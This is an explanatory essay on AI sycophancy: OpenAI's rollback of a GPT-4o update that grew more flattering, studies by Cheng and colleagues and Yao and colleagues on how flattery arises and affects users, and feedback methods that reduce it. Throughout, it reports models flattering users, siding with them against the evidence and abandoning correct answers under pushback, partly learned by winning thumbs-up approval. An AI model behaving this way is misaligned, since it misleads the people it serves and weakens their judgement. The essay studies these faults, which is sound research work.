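The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including newer data and changes to the use of memory. Another change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company thought the user feedback had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

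Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

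The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs up and thumbs down, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly on those reactions. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, the flattery could appear as an improvement in the test. Meta's training on heart reactions, which made replies more cheerful, carried the same risk.

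OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try models before release, and treat behaviour or personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good.

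The episode shows that users' approval can mislead a developer with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI published no figures and no test of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It also doesn't show that every reward based on human feedback encourages flattery, since OpenAI says its main reward signal restrained flattery.

### What flattery does to the people who receive it

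*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people to measure flattery in personal advice. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases chosen, the top-voted response said they were, but the models sided with the user 51% of the time on average. In one case, reported by The Decoder, a user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human response said visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

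On more general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions 47% more than people did. This seems to mean 47 percentage points, because the study compares the models with a human rate of 39%. The figures exclude the many answers that took no clear side. The human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, and a user's friends might be less critical.

The team then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in one of four conflicts, and read an AI reply that either took their side or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The team instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the flattering model, on scales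 of 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust).

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

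People preferred the flattering model, even though it made them less willing to repair a relationship. They called both models objective or fair about equally often, so many seem not to have recognised the flattery. Making the replies sound friendlier did not change how people judged the conflict, which suggests that the model's verdict mattered more than its warmth. The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

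These effects may be larger than those of ordinary flattery compared with balanced advice, because the second experiment compared the flattering model with one instructed to find fault and included no neutral model. The conflicts were also deliberately ambiguous, so some people may have been right not to apologise. The study measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, not what they later did. The effect on willingness to make amends was modest, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.75 to −0.22.

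Cheng and colleagues published an expanded version in *Science* in March 2026, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They reported that the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that a single interaction could reduce people's willingness to take responsibility. Not every study finds that flattery increases trust. In a randomised experiment in 2024, María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy lowered it, even though participants could check the answers. People may recognise flattery more easily when they can check facts than when they are judging who behaved badly.

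The preprint's tests date from March to August 2025, so its rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Developers now publish their own sycophancy results. Anthropic, for example, said that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on measures of sycophancy and encouraging users' delusions. A relative improvement on a company's own tests doesn't show how often the model still flatters people.

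### Sycophancy without human feedback

If models are sycophantic before any preference training, RLHF can't be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

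This let them separate two quantities that a count of changed answers combines. The lead is how much more likely the model's own answer is than the suggested one, measured in log-odds, and the push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, it can switch. If further training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer, although the suggestion now affects it twice as much.

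Every base model already gave some sources more weight than others, such as a professor over an unreliable stranger. Further training made the models much harder to sway but mostly preserved this ranking. However, some of the influence had nothing to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it moved the models at least half as far as a professor's claim that B was correct. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that sycophancy is hard to distinguish from related behaviour, and they criticise researchers for not studying whether people perceive it.

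Giving in during a conversation had a different origin. When a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user suggested a specific wrong answer, models with further training switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had initially answered correctly. The same suggestion placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of answers.

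The habit of giving in to users appeared after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any training on preferences. In Tülu 3, the SFT version gave in the most and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 the habit grew at every training stage. Human feedback may still have contributed indirectly, because some of Tülu 3's SFT examples came from chatbots trained on preferences.

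Yao and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier, and had them answer with a single letter. The results may not apply to models that reason before answering, but they help explain why earlier studies disagreed. Researchers who put a user's opinion in the prompt often found sycophancy in base models, whereas those who argued with an assistant after it had answered found a behaviour that further training had introduced.

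### Feedback that rewards flattery less

Developers can choose who gives the feedback. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief in the prompt. Lambert suggests the same in his newsletter Interconnects and calls the question understudied. In ChatGPT's thumbs-up data and Anthropic's early preference data, the people who wrote the prompts also judged the answers, whereas InstructGPT's raters judged answers to other people's prompts. None of these studies compared the two arrangements with everything else held fixed.

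Independent raters can still be wrong, as the crowd workers were about the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining the judgements of more people or giving raters help in evaluating answers. Better judgements could reduce sycophancy substantially. They had a model write persuasive defences of the hardest misconceptions and used best-of-4,096 sampling to look for truthful answers among its attempts. When Claude 2's reward model chose the answers, about 75% were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the selection always favoured a truthful answer if there was one.

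They also reduced sycophancy without collecting any new feedback. Before the reward model scored an answer, they added a short exchange in which the user asked for the truth and told the assistant to ignore the user's opinions. Best-of-n sampling with these scores consistently produced less sycophantic answers than sampling with the ordinary scores. The reward model could evidently distinguish honest answers from flattering ones better than its usual scores suggested.

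Training a model never to back down would make it keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Yao and colleagues propose that a model should keep a firmly held answer when a user merely objects, give more weight to credible sources than to discredited ones, and yield more readily when it was already unsure. None of the models they tested did all three, but each behaviour appeared in at least one.
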